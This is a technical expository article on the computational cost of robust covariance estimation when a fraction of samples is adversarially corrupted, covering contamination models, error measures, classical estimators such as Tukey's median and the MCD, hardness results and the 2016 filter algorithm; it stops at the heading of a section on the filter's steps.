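# The computational cost of robust covariance estimation under adversarial corruption

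## What it means to estimate a covariance matrix when some samples are adversarial

The covariance matrix Σ of a random vector X with d coordinates is a d × d table of how those coordinates vary together. The entry in row i and column j is the covariance of coordinates i and j, and the diagonal entries are the variances. Principal component analysis, factor analysis and some versions of regression start from an estimate of this matrix. The estimate is easy to get from clean data, but robust covariance estimation is the same task when some of the data are wrong, perhaps in the most damaging way possible. The difficulty then has turned out to be less the number of samples needed than the time needed to compute a good estimate.

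Most of the theory concerns the centred Gaussian distribution N(0, Σ), a bell curve in d dimensions with mean zero and covariance Σ. For any direction, that is, any unit vector v, the projection of X on v is an ordinary one-dimensional Gaussian with variance vᵀΣv. So Σ contains the variance in every direction, not only along the d axes. When the mean is zero, Σ equals the average value of XXᵀ, the matrix of all products of two coordinates of X, and the obvious estimate from N samples X₁, …, X_N is the average of those matrices over the data:

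Σ̂ = (X₁X₁ᵀ + … + X_N X_Nᵀ) / N

This is the sample covariance. Assuming a zero mean loses almost no generality. If the mean is unknown, we can pair the samples and replace each pair with its difference divided by √2. For uncorrupted pairs, the result has mean zero and covariance Σ. This halves the number of samples and at most doubles the corrupted fraction, since one corrupted sample spoils its pair.

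### What the adversary may do

The standard model of bad data is ε-corruption, also called strong contamination. In the version in *Faster Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Covariance Estimation* (Cheng, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2019), N independent samples are drawn from the true distribution. An adversary inspects all of them and replaces εN with any points it likes. The algorithm receives the resulting N points without being told which were replaced. The samples drawn from the distribution are the clean samples, and the adversary's points are the outliers. The fraction ε is a small constant, such as 0.01. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) places no limit on the adversary's computing power.

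Few datasets are corrupted by a real adversary. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) discusses both biological datasets, where outliers occur naturally (for example, when several studies are pooled), and data poisoning, where an attacker inserts fake examples into a machine-learning model's training data. The definition assumes an adversary mostly to cover every case, since an estimator that withstands this adversary also withstands any other corruption of the same number of samples.

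Huber's contamination model, from 1964, gives the adversary less power. Each sample comes from the mixture (1 − ε)N(0, Σ) + εQ, where Q is any distribution the adversary fixes in advance. The adversary can add outliers but cannot remove clean samples or choose the outliers based on which clean samples were drawn.

Letting the adversary remove samples, as well as add them, makes a difference. Suppose Σ is the identity matrix I, ε is 0.01, and the adversary picks a direction v and replaces the one per cent of samples farthest out along v, on either side, with zero vectors. Those samples carry more than eight per cent of the variance along v, so the sample variance there falls from 1 to about 0.92. An adversary in Huber's model who adds the same number of zero vectors lowers it only to 0.99. In general, cutting off the extreme ε-fraction of a Gaussian removes variance of order ε log(1/ε), and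 this quantity also appears in the error bounds of the fast algorithms.

An adversary who sees the samples before corrupting them can also force an algorithm to use more samples, but only polynomially more. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, proved that Huber's model is equivalent to a version in which the adversary adds points after looking at the data. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, extended the result to every kind of corruption, including replacement. Their construction draws many more samples and runs the old algorithm on a random subset of them. If the old algorithm needs n samples, their bound requires at least order n⁴, which turns d² samples into d⁸. Some increase is unavoidable in general. Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust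 Mean Testing*, showed that testing whether a Gaussian has mean zero may take about n^(4/3) samples against an adversary who looks at the data before adding points, when n samples are enough against one who adds them blindly. The models therefore agree on whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists, but the exponent can depend on the adversary, so a comparison between d³ and d⁵ has to specify which one is meant.

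### Outliers as long as clean samples

A single outlier can ruin the sample covariance. A point at distance t from the origin in direction v adds t²/N to the estimated variance along v, and the adversary can make t as large as it likes. With a million samples and t equal to a million, the estimate rises by a million. An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest fraction of bad data that can push its estimate arbitrarily far off. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2015) gives the breakdown point of the sample covariance as 1/(N + 1).

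The natural repair, deleting points that lie too far out, works tolerably well in one dimension but not in high dimensions, because clean samples are themselves far from the origin. When Σ = I, the squared length of a clean sample is a sum of d squared standard Gaussians, so it has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). For d = 10,000, the squared length is about 10,000 ± 141, so the length is about 100 ± 0.7. Nearly all clean samples therefore lie in a thin shell of radius about √d.

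Now let ε = 0.01 and let the adversary place half its outliers at √d·v and half at −√d·v, for some unit vector v. Each outlier has length exactly 100. A rule that deletes everything longer than 105, say, removes practically no clean sample and no outlier either. The two halves balance, so the mean stays at zero and gives nothing away. Yet the variance along v is now

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10,000 ≈ 101

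where it ought to be 1. The error is about εd. It grows with the dimension while the fraction of bad data stays fixed.

Checking coordinates one at a time does not reveal the outliers. If every entry of v is 1/√d, then each outlier is a vector of all ones or all minus ones, so each of its coordinates is one standard deviation from the mean, which is an ordinary value. The variance of each coordinate is still 1, but the covariance between each pair of coordinates rises from 0 to 0.01. This shift is small in any one entry, but it occurs in about a hundred million entries and always has the same sign.

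Along v, the outliers are easy to spot because they lie at ±100, while clean samples lie mostly between −3 and 3. But the algorithm does not know v, and 10,000 dimensions contain far too many directions to try each one. If the adversary had scattered the same outliers in random directions at the same distance, their average contribution would have been εI, exactly what the missing clean samples would have contributed, and the sample covariance would have remained a good estimate. Diakonikolas and Kane make the corresponding point about means, that an algorithm needs to find only the outliers that line up in a common direction. Covariance estimation has a further complication when Σ is not the identity. The length of a sample X should then be measured as the length of Σ^(-1/2)X, so even deciding which points are distant requires the matrix one is trying to estimate.

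### Two measures of error

How bad is an estimate Σ̂? Comparing Σ̂ and Σ entry by entry, or by the plain difference Σ̂ − Σ, mixes up the units. Suppose one coordinate has variance 1 and another has variance 0.000001. An error of 0.01 is small for the first and ten thousand times too large for the second. The ratio of the largest eigenvalue of Σ to the smallest is its condition number κ, here a million, and a large κ makes the plain difference nearly useless as a guide. The remedy is to rescale space so that the true covariance becomes the identity, and to look at

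E = Σ^(-1/2) Σ̂ Σ^(-1/2) − I

If Σ̂ is exact, E is zero. Any invertible linear change of the data, such as measuring one coordinate in grams instead of kilograms, transforms Σ and Σ̂ in the same way and leaves the size of E unchanged. The eigenvalues of E are λ₁, …, λ_d.

The relative spectral error is the largest |λᵢ|. If it equals 0.1, the estimated variance in every direction is within 10% of the true variance. This guarantee suits someone who needs accurate variances, for example to find the directions in which the data spread most.

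The relative Frobenius error is the square root of λ₁² + … + λ_d², so it combines the errors over all directions. Some papers call it the Mahalanobis distance. It is never smaller than the relative spectral error and can be up to √d times as large. It is useful because it is linked to total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For two centred Gaussians, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart distributions are, is half the sum of λᵢ − log(1 + λᵢ). When the errors are small, this is about a quarter of the squared Frobenius error, and Pinsker's inequality then bounds the total variation distance by a constant times the Frobenius error. *Robust Gaussian Covariance Estimation in Nearly-Matrix Multiplication Time* (Li and Ye, 2020) notes that a bound of the same form holds in the other direction,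 and *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians with the same mean* (Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad, 2018) gives explicit upper and lower bounds that differ only by a constant factor. A small relative Frobenius error therefore means that N(0, Σ̂) and N(0, Σ) give nearly the same probability to every event.

Relative spectral error and relative Frobenius error can differ greatly. In 10,000 dimensions, an estimate that overstates the variance in every direction by 10% has a relative spectral error of 0.1 but a relative Frobenius error of 0.1 × √10,000 = 10. The Frobenius error is the better measure if the aim is to learn the distribution. For example, if the data are Gaussian with identity covariance, a sample has squared length near 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 141. Under the estimate, the squared length would be near 11,000, so one sample is enough to tell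 the two distributions apart.

Some algorithms guarantee only that the plain Frobenius norm of Σ̂ − Σ is small compared with the largest eigenvalue of Σ. When κ is bounded, this bound is as good as a relative guarantee, up to constants. When κ is large, it allows the kind of mistake described above, and Li and Ye even say that it carries no meaningful statistical guarantee.

### How many samples the problem needs

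Without corruption, the sample covariance has relative Frobenius error of order d/√N. Σ has about d²/2 free entries, and after rescaling the estimate of each is off by roughly 1/√N, so the square root of the sum of squared errors is of order d/√N. Reducing the error to ε therefore takes on the order of d²/ε² samples, and no other estimator improves on this by more than a constant factor.

Spectral accuracy is much cheaper. Diakonikolas and colleagues record the standard bound for Σ = I: the chance that the sample covariance has spectral error above t is at most

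4 exp(Ad − BN·min(t, t²))

with fixed constants A and B. The term BN·min(t, t²) describes how quickly the estimate settles down in one direction. The term Ad pays for demanding it in all directions at once, since a grid fine enough to stand for every direction has exponentially many points in d. Once N exceeds a suitable multiple of d, the bound is tiny for any constant t. The matching bound for the Frobenius norm has Ad² in place of Ad, because the grid there has to cover d × d matrices. With d = 10,000, constant spectral accuracy takes some multiple of ten thousand samples, and Frobenius error 0.01 takes some multiple of 10¹².

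Corruption adds a floor that no amount of data removes. Take two centred Gaussians whose total variation distance is about ε. By altering roughly an ε-fraction of the samples from one, an adversary can make them look exactly like samples from the other. An algorithm that sees the result cannot know which Gaussian was the true one, so for at least one of them it errs by an amount of order ε, even with infinitely many samples. The best possible relative Frobenius error under corruption is of order

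ε + d/√N

which means that N of order d²/ε² is again the natural sample size: beyond it, extra data cannot lower the total by more than a constant factor. An error bound of this kind, which depends on ε and does not grow with d once there are enough samples, is dimension-independent. Deleting distant points gives nothing of the sort, as the error of εd showed.

*Statistical Guarantees for Covariance Estimation with Adversarial Corruption under Constraints* (Ozminkowski, Jiang and Neykov, 2026) studies the same error floor when Σ is known in advance to belong to a restricted set, such as matrices that are mostly zeros and have eigenvalues bounded above and below. It proves a lower bound of order ε² on the squared Frobenius error and gives an estimator that achieves order ε² log²(1/ε). Both bounds also include a sampling term that depends on the size of the set. The unsquared error therefore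 has a gap of a factor of log(1/ε), about 4.6 when ε is 0.01. The logarithm comes from a trimmed mean in the estimation procedure, so it may reflect the method more than the problem.

The corresponding rate for spectral error is smaller. Chen and colleagues showed, under Huber's model and for covariances with a bounded largest eigenvalue, that the best squared spectral error is of order max(d/N, ε²). So in principle, about d/ε² samples are enough to reach spectral error ε despite the outliers. Their estimator is hard to compute in high dimension, and evidence since 2017 suggests that fast algorithms need more samples.

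### How much computing the clean problem takes

The fair benchmark for running times is the time it takes to compute the sample covariance. If the samples are the columns of a d × N matrix, the sample covariance is that matrix times its transpose, divided by N. T(N, d) denotes the time this multiplication takes. The schoolbook method computes d² entries, each a sum of N products, so it takes about Nd² steps. This is d⁴ steps when N = d², the smallest sample size that Frobenius accuracy allows.

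Faster methods exist. The exponent ω is the smallest power for which one can multiply two d × d matrices in about d^ω steps; the schoolbook method has exponent 3, and the bound that Cheng and colleagues used in 2019 was about 2.37. Cutting a d × d² matrix into d square blocks would then give d × d^2.37 = d^3.37. Algorithms designed for rectangular matrices do slightly better, and the 2019 figure for a d × d² matrix times its transpose was d^3.26. For larger N one cuts the data into N/d² blocks of that shape, multiplies each block by its transpose and adds the results. (The exponents have moved a little since.)

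Bounds of this kind are usually written with a tilde. O(f) means at most a constant times f, and Õ(f) also allows a factor of some power of log f, so d^3.26 log⁵ d is Õ(d^3.26). A robust algorithm with running time Õ(T(N, d)) would take no longer, up to logarithmic factors, than computing the estimate that ignores outliers.

For d = 10,000 and N = d², schoolbook matrix multiplication takes 10¹⁶ steps and fast rectangular multiplication takes about 10¹³. Both counts ignore constant factors, which are so large for the fast method that its count is useful for theoretical comparison but doesn't predict running time on any machine. Reading the data alone takes Nd = 10¹² steps.

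## Estimators from before 2016 that needed few samples and exponential time

Statisticians knew how to withstand outliers long before anyone could do it quickly in high dimensions. In one dimension, sorting the samples is enough to compute robust estimates quickly. The median is the middle sample, and the interquartile range, the distance between the samples a quarter and three quarters of the way along, measures the spread. For a Gaussian, this range is about 1.35 standard deviations. An adversary who moves one sample to infinity shifts the median and each quartile by at most one place in the sorted order.

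For a Gaussian with known mean zero, the median of the squared samples is βσ² with β ≈ 0.455, which gives an estimate of the variance. If the adversary replaces one per cent of the samples, the new median still lies between the 49th and 51st percentiles of the clean squared samples. The estimated variance is therefore off by at most about five per cent, however large the outliers are. Sorting the N samples to find the median takes about N log N steps.

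### Tukey's median

John Tukey proposed a high-dimensional version of the median in a 1975 conference paper. The depth of a point η is the smallest fraction of samples that a hyperplane through η can have on one side, and Tukey's median is the deepest point. In one dimension, this is the ordinary median.

Outliers can change depth only slightly, because replacing εN samples changes the fraction on one side of any plane by at most ε. With plenty of clean Gaussian samples, the true mean has depth close to 1/2, so after the corruption it still has depth at least about 1/2 − ε, and so does the deepest point. Suppose Σ = I and a candidate lies at distance r from the true mean. The plane through the candidate perpendicular to the line joining it to the mean has only a fraction 1 − Φ(r) of the clean samples on the side away from the mean, where Φ is the standard Gaussian distribution function. The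 candidate's depth is therefore at most 1 − Φ(r) + ε. For the deepest point, the two bounds together give Φ(r) ≤ 1/2 + 2ε, which does not depend on the dimension and means r is at most about 0.05 when ε = 0.01.

The coordinatewise median, which takes the median of each coordinate separately, is far easier to compute, but it fails in the same way as the coordinate-by-coordinate checks in the earlier example. An adversary who replaces one per cent of the samples with points far out along the all-ones direction shifts each coordinate's median by only about 0.013, but across 10,000 coordinates these shifts add up to a distance of 1.3. Chen and colleagues proved general bounds under Huber's model. The squared error of Tukey's median is of order max(d/N, ε²), which is the best possible, while that of the coordinatewise median is of order d·max(1/N, ε²). Tukey's median therefore keeps the accuracy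 of clean data with up to about √(dN) outliers, while the coordinatewise median does so with only up to about √N. The breakdown point of Tukey's median is 1/3.

### Ellipsoids and determinants

Peter Rousseeuw introduced two covariance estimators in the mid-1980s. The minimum volume ellipsoid (MVE) is the smallest ellipsoid that contains h of the N samples, with h usually about N/2. Its shape, suitably rescaled, is the covariance estimate. In one dimension, the MVE is the shortest interval containing half the data, which is similar to the interquartile range. The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) estimator finds the h samples whose sample covariance has the smallest determinant, and returns that covariance times a correction factor. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so it also measures a volume.

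Both estimators resist outliers because they can ignore nearly half the data. If at least h samples are clean, some subset of h samples has a moderate volume, and any subset that includes a sufficiently remote outlier has a larger one. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) gives the exact breakdown point of the MCD for samples in general position as the smaller of N − h + 1 and h − d, divided by N. With five samples per dimension, the minimum the paper recommends, the best choice of h gives a breakdown point of about 40 per cent, which approaches 50 per cent as N grows. Both estimators also transform correctly when the units of the data change.

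One example with real data uses measurements of malic acid and proline in 59 Italian wines. The sample covariance gives a correlation of −0.37 and makes about three wines look mildly unusual. The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) estimator gives a correlation of 0.10 and reveals eight outliers. These outliers had distorted the sample covariance so much that they no longer stood out clearly, an effect called masking.

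On clean data, the MCD is less accurate than the sample covariance. When h is half the samples and d = 10, its variance estimates have an efficiency of 20.5 per cent relative to the sample covariance, so they need about five times as many samples for the same accuracy. When d = 2, the efficiency is 6 per cent. Recomputing the covariance from all samples that the first estimate does not flag as outliers raises the efficiency to 82 per cent for d = 10 and 45.5 per cent for d = 2.

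A more serious weakness appears in high dimensions. The breakdown point guarantees only that the error stays finite, so the error can still be enormous. For example, when d = 10,000, Σ = I, h = N/2 and N is large, an adversary can place one per cent of the samples at ±t·v for a single direction v. These outliers make up two per cent of any subset that includes them all. They contribute nothing to the variance in the other 9,999 directions, so each of those variances falls by two per cent. Compared with a random half of the clean samples, the product of those variances falls by a factor of about 10⁸⁸. Along v the variance rises to about 0.02t², which is 2 × 10¹⁰ if t is a million. The determinant still falls by a factor of more than 10⁷⁷, whereas the best choice of clean samples alone, the half nearest the origin, lowers it by a factor of only about 10⁴⁹. The exact MCD therefore includes the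 outliers and estimates the variance along v as more than ten billion, when the true value is 1. Unlimited computing time would not help, because the defect is in the quantity being minimised. The deepest point in Tukey's sense does not have this defect, because it is defined by checking each direction separately.

### Counting the search

Each of these definitions requires a search. Tukey's depth, for example, is a minimum over all directions. One might search only a finite net, a list of unit vectors such that every direction lies within distance 1/2 of some vector on the list. Each vector covers less than a fraction 2^−(d−1) of the sphere, so the net has more than 2^(d−1) vectors. For d = 100 that is over 6 × 10²⁹ vectors, and a computer checking a billion a second would need about 2 × 10¹³ years. An accurate answer requires an even larger net.

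Computing the MCD requires minimizing over subsets of the samples, and there are about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50 samples out of 100. Even if exactly 1% of the samples were known to be corrupted, trying every way to delete 1% of them would mean checking "N choose εN" cases with ε = 0.01, or about 2.6 × 10²³ for N = 1,000. This number grows exponentially in N, and N must be at least of order d² for Frobenius accuracy. For d = 10,000 and N = d², the number of cases has about 2.4 million digits.

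Some exact algorithms reduce this computation. *An Optimal Randomized Algorithm for Maximum Tukey Depth* (Chan, 2004) gives a method that finds Tukey's median in expected time of order N^(d−1) for any fixed d of at least 3. *The complexity of computing the MCD estimator* (Bernholt and Fischer, 2004) gives an algorithm for the MCD that is polynomial in N when d is fixed, where others had expected exponential time. But both running times have d in the exponent, so these algorithms are practical only for small d. With a thousand samples in ten dimensions, Chan's method already takes about 10²⁷ steps.

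### Hardness results, and what they leave open

A better algorithm almost certainly cannot remove the exponential running time of the exact estimators. *The Densest Hemisphere Problem* (Johnson and Preparata, 1978) studies how to find the hemisphere that contains the most of N given points on a sphere. It proves that a discretised version is NP-complete when N and d can both grow, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. It also gives a polynomial-time algorithm for fixed d. *Exact computation of the halfspace depth* (2014) explains that computing Tukey's depth is essentially the same problem. If the samples are projected onto a sphere centred at η, the halfspace through η with the fewest samples lies opposite the densest hemisphere. Even checking the depth of one proposed point is therefore hard, and the exact estimators must also search for the deepest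 point.

Bernholt and Fischer proved that computing the MCD is NP-hard when the dimension varies. Bernholt's *Robust Estimators are Hard to Compute* (2006) extended this result to the MVE, the older, projection-based Stahel–Donoho estimator, and several robust regression methods.

These theorems concern particular estimators, and a different estimator might be both robust and easy to compute. In *Algorithms and Hardness for Robust Subspace Recovery*, Hardt and Moitra (2012) asked whether such an estimator exists for a related problem, which is to find an unknown k-dimensional subspace that contains many of N given points in d dimensions. This is robust covariance estimation in the extreme case where the clean data have zero variance in some directions.

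Their algorithm draws d of the points at random and checks whether they are linearly dependent. If the points are otherwise in general position, any dependence involves only points of the k-dimensional subspace, and at least k + 1 of them, so it reveals the subspace. On average, a draw contains more than k points of the subspace exactly when the subspace holds more than a fraction k/d of the data. Above that threshold, the algorithm succeeds in polynomial time. It therefore tolerates almost half the data being outliers when k = d/2, but fewer than one outlier in d points when the subspace is a hyperplane (k = d − 1).

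Below the threshold, they proved the problem hard under the small set expansion hypothesis, the conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish a graph in which some small set of vertices has nearly all its edges inside it from a graph with no such set. Their reduction turns the graph into a set of points. If the small set exists, some k-dimensional subspace contains almost a fraction k/d of the points, and otherwise every such subspace contains only a tiny fraction of that many. For hyperplanes, they cite an earlier proof of NP-hardness, which doesn't depend on this hypothesis. *Learning Confidence Ellipsoids and Applications to Robust Subspace Recovery* (Gao, Shan and colleagues, 2025) builds on the same construction to show that even approximating the smallest ellipsoid around most of the points is hard under the hypothesis.

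These hardness results are all worst-case. The reductions choose the position of every point, including those that represent good data. In robust covariance estimation, the adversary places only εN points, and the other (1 − ε)N are a random Gaussian sample, minus any points the adversary deleted, with known tails and fourth moments. An algorithm may use those facts, and it may fail on datasets that such a process would almost never produce. The NP-hardness of Tukey's median does not rule out an efficient estimator either. Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues (2018) point out in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* that under a Gaussian model any two good estimates are close to each other, so an efficient algorithm with small error also finds a point near Tukey's median. Evidence since 2017 suggests that some versions of the problem remain hard even with random clean data when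 N is much smaller than d².

### What people ran instead

In practice statisticians used heuristics. The best known is FastMCD, published by Rousseeuw and Van Driessen in 1999, which repeats a concentration step. The step starts from h samples, which can be chosen arbitrarily the first time, and computes their mean and covariance. It then measures the distance of all N samples from that mean, relative to that covariance, and keeps the h nearest. The covariance of the new subset never has a larger determinant than that of the old one, and the determinants are equal only if the mean and covariance are unchanged. The process therefore eventually stops, usually soon, but the final subset may not have the smallest possible determinant.

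FastMCD guards against this by starting many times. Each start draws d + 1 samples at random, the fewest that determine a covariance, and grows them into a subset of size h. After two concentration steps per start, the algorithm keeps the ten most promising subsets and repeats the steps on those until they converge. Because the initial draw is small, some start is likely to contain no outliers when d is small, but not when d is large. With 20 per cent outliers, a draw of d + 1 samples is clean about one time in 12 when d = 10, one time in 88,000 when d = 50 and one time in six billion when d = 100. A start with a few outliers can still lead to a good estimate, but this is not guaranteed. Bernholt constructed a dataset on which the R routine for least trimmed squares, a regression relative of the MCD, had a probability below 0.0001 of finding the correct answer.

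A deterministic variant, DetMCD, replaces the random starts with a fixed set and loses exact invariance under changes of units. FastMCD and DetMCD both remain in use, and *RobPy* (2024), a Python package of robust methods, offers them as its two ways to compute the MCD.

Peter Huber, who had founded much of the subject in 1964, wrote in a 1997 retrospective (quoted by Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues) that a practical method should work "not merely on small, but also on medium sized regression problems", such as one with a 2000 by 50 matrix. Fifty dimensions is modest, but the requirement seemed to Huber to exclude all the recent proposals with high breakdown points. FastMCD came out two years later, without a guarantee.

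Some algorithms were both fast and provably correct, but their guarantees weakened as the dimension d grew. Deleting distant points, for example, can leave an error of order εd in the covariance and ε√d in the mean. According to Diakonikolas and colleagues, every efficient algorithm known before their own for learning a high-dimensional Gaussian had an error that grew polynomially in d. Such an algorithm is useful only when ε is below about 1/poly(d), one over some power of the dimension. For the covariance computed after deleting distant points, at d = 10,000, that means fewer than one bad sample in ten thousand. A semidefinite programming method for principal component analysis had a similar limit, allowing at most a fraction 1/r of outliers when the clean data had rank r.

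### The accuracy that unlimited computation allows

When running time is unlimited, Tukey's median is a better model for covariance estimation than the MCD. In 2015, Chen and colleagues extended its idea to covariance by defining matrix depth. For a candidate matrix Γ and a direction u, they compute the fraction of samples with (uᵀX)² ≤ uᵀΓu and the fraction with (uᵀX)² ≥ uᵀΓu, and keep the smaller. The depth of Γ is the minimum of this value over all directions. For clean Gaussian data, about half the samples fall on each side in every direction when Γ = βΣ, with the same β ≈ 0.455 as in one dimension. The estimator therefore finds the deepest matrix and divides it by β.

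The argument for Tukey's median carries over almost unchanged. After an ε-corruption, the matrix βΣ still has depth at least about 1/2 − ε, so the deepest matrix does too. When ε = 0.01, the deepest matrix must therefore split the clean samples between 48:52 and 52:48 in every direction. The estimated variance is then within ten per cent of the true variance in every direction, for any dimension and any condition number, as long as N is a large enough multiple of d. The relative spectral error is of order ε, without the factor log(1/ε) that appears when an estimator averages squared samples, because a median does not depend on how far out the tails reach.

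Chen and colleagues also showed that known structure in Σ reduces the error from sampling but not the error from corruption. If Σ has nonzero entries only within k places of the diagonal, the best squared spectral error is of order max((k + log d)/N, ε²). For k = 10 and d = 10,000, the sampling term is about 19/N, compared with 10,000/N in the general problem. If all correlations lie within an unknown block of s coordinates, the sampling term is s·log(ed/s)/N, where e is the base of natural logarithms. The same estimator achieves these rates if it searches over matrices with the right structure and uses a matching set of directions. It also works for elliptical distributions, which have ellipsoidal contours like the Gaussian but may have much heavier tails, if only the shape of Σ is needed.

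Matrix depth depends on knowing that shape, however, since β comes from the Gaussian curve. Abdalla and Zhivotovskiy (2022), in *Covariance Estimation*, dropped this assumption. They allow any distribution with mean zero whose moments up to some order p ≥ 4 are, in every direction, comparable to the variance there. Their estimator for p = 4 replaces each squared projection (vᵀX)² by a fixed cap whenever it exceeds the cap, averages the results over the samples, and picks the matrix whose variances match these averages best in the worst direction v. Its spectral error is at most of order

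‖Σ‖ · (√(r/N) + ε^(1−2/p))

where ‖Σ‖ is the largest eigenvalue and r is the effective rank, the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest. The effective rank never exceeds d and may be far smaller. If one eigenvalue is 1 and the other 9,999 are 0.001, then r is about 11, and a few hundred samples do the work of a few hundred thousand. The price is that the bound is relative to the largest eigenvalue only, so it is no use for the 9,999 small ones.

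Under a four-moment assumption, the corruption term is √ε, or 0.1 when ε = 0.01. For distributions with tails as light as the Gaussian's, it is ε log(1/ε), or about 0.05 for the same ε. Abdalla and Zhivotovskiy proved that neither term can be improved. The logarithm is unavoidable because the adversary can remove the tails of the data, and an estimator that does not know the exact shape of the distribution cannot infer what was removed.

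In 2026, Ozminkowski and colleagues used a tournament to prove the near-optimal rate for the Frobenius norm under constraints. They cover the permitted set of matrices with a coarse grid of candidates, choose a winner, cover its neighbourhood with a grid twice as fine, and repeat. To compare two candidates Σ₁ and Σ₂, they score each sample X by which candidate is closer to XXᵀ and by how much. They pick the better candidate using a trimmed mean of the scores when the two are close together, and a median when they are far apart. Because candidates can beat each other in a cycle, each round's winner is chosen by measuring the distance from each candidate to the farthest one that beats it, and taking the candidate with the smallest distance.

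The rate depends on how many candidates a fine grid needs within a small ball. When the only constraint is that the eigenvalues lie between two fixed positive numbers, the logarithm of that number is at most of order d², and the squared error is at most of order

max(d²/N, ε² log²(1/ε))

for ε below 1/32. Apart from the logarithm, this is the floor from the total variation argument, and it needs only about d² samples to take effect. But a grid whose size has a logarithm of order d² can have e^(d²) members, up to a constant in the exponent, which is far more than the 2^d directions of a net.

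None of these three results comes with a fast algorithm. Abdalla and Zhivotovskiy explicitly set computation aside. Chen and colleagues released software for matrix depth and recommended it for up to about ten dimensions. They called it an urgent question whether a provably polynomial-time algorithm could reach the same rates.

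## The 2016 filter, which finds outliers by the variance they create

The question that Chen and colleagues called urgent had a largely positive answer within a year. In 2016, Diakonikolas and colleagues published polynomial-time algorithms whose error for Gaussian data does not grow with the dimension. Lai, Rao and Vempala independently found a method whose error for the mean grows only like √log d. Both rest on the same observation, which is easiest to follow when the clean samples come from N(μ, I), a Gaussian with known covariance and unknown mean. (Since a covariance matrix is itself the mean of XXᵀ, a more elaborate version of the argument handles covariances too.)

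### Why shifting the mean costs variance

Suppose a fraction ε of the data are outliers, all at distance δ from μ in one direction v. They shift the sample mean by εδ and raise the variance along v by about εδ². To shift the mean by s, the adversary needs δ = s/ε, which adds about s²/ε to the variance. With ε = 0.01, a shift of 0.1 therefore adds about 1 to a variance that should be 1.

Take d = 10,000, ε = 0.01 and δ = 100, so that every outlier is about as far from μ as a clean sample is. The sample mean moves by 1. The variance along v becomes

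0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.99 × 100² ≈ 100

The algorithm is not given v, but it does not have to search for it. The top eigenvector of the sample covariance is the direction in which the data vary most, and the largest eigenvalue is the variance in that direction. Standard numerical methods find both quickly. A single eigenvector computation therefore replaces the search over exponentially many directions that made Tukey's median so slow to compute.

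If the top eigenvalue is 1 + λ, the outliers add at most about λ to the variance in any direction. Reversing the calculation above shows that such outliers can shift the mean by at most about √(ελ). In the example, λ is about 99, and √(0.01 × 99) is about 1, which is the true shift. A small top eigenvalue therefore guarantees that the sample mean is accurate, whatever the outliers look like. The mean can also be accurate when the top eigenvalue is large, since the balanced outliers at ±100v in the earlier example produce an equally large eigenvalue without shifting the mean.

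The bound needs one more term, because the adversary can also delete clean samples and so make room for outliers. Deleting the farthest one per cent along v, as in the earlier example, leaves a variance there of about 0.92. The adversary can then put the replacements at distance 2.9 on one side, and the variance returns to 1. The mean has moved by 0.029 and the eigenvalue gives no sign of it. For a general ε the hidden shift is of order ε√log(1/ε), so the full bound on the error of the sample mean is, up to a constant factor,

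√(ελ) + ε√log(1/ε)

Sampling noise also raises the top eigenvalue of the sample covariance, which is about (1 + √(d/N))² when Σ = I and there are no outliers. For d = 10,000, this is 1.02 with 10⁸ samples but 1.21 with 10⁶, and in the smaller sample the noise would hide a modest group of outliers.

### What the clean samples must satisfy

The proofs put everything they need from the clean data into one condition, called stability. In the version that Diakonikolas and Kane give, a set S of clean samples is (ε, η)-stable if, for every direction v and every subset that keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε of S,

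- the subset's mean along v is within η of the true mean, and
- the subset's average squared distance from the true mean along v is within η²/ε of 1.

The requirement covers every large subset because the adversary decides which clean samples survive. Random data can meet it despite the number of subsets, since for a fixed v the worst subset is the one that loses a tail. Cutting an ε-tail off a Gaussian moves its mean by order ε√log(1/ε) and its variance by order ε log(1/ε). Applying this to a grid of directions extends the bound to all v. About d/ε² Gaussian samples are stable, with high probability, for η of order ε√log(1/ε).

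Stability turns the rough argument above into a proof. Split the corrupted data into the surviving clean samples and the outliers, and let g be the distance between the means of these two groups. Along the line that joins the two means, the variance of the whole dataset is exactly

(1 − ε) × (variance of the clean part) + ε × (variance of the outliers) + ε(1 − ε)g²

The total variance is at most 1 + λ. By stability, the clean part contributes at least about 1 − η²/ε, and the outliers' own variance cannot be negative. So ε(1 − ε)g² is at most of order λ + η²/ε, which makes g at most of order √(λ/ε) + η/ε. The outliers pull the overall mean away from the clean mean by εg, which is at most of order √(ελ) + η, and the clean mean is itself within η of μ. The error is therefore at most of order η + √(ελ), whatever the dimension.

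Nor does it use the Gaussian curve, except through η. Weaker assumptions on the clean data give a larger η and a larger error. Diakonikolas and Kane list these cases, to which the last two columns add values for ε = 0.01 and d = 10,000, leaving out constants and logarithms of d:

| Clean distribution | Error in the mean | Samples | Error | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance I, tails no heavier than a Gaussian's | ε√log(1/ε) | d/ε² | 0.02 | 10⁸ |
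| Covariance I, bounded fourth moments | ε^(3/4) | d/ε^(3/2) | 0.03 | 10⁷ |
| Variance at most 1 in every direction | √ε | d/ε | 0.1 | 10⁶ |

Up to constants, these errors are the best possible for their classes, even with unlimited computing time. For example, a distribution with bounded variance can put one per cent of its probability at distance 10 from the rest. That part moves the mean by 0.1 and adds about 1 to the variance. If an adversary deletes the samples from it, no algorithm can detect the shift in the mean.

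For an exact Gaussian, the lowest achievable error is smaller, of order ε, and Tukey's median reaches it. Under Huber's model, a later and more complicated filter also reaches it in polynomial time. For an adversary who can also remove samples, Diakonikolas and Kane cite a proof that ε√log(1/ε) is the best error possible for a broad class of fast algorithms, those that use the data only through estimated averages.

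### The filter step by step

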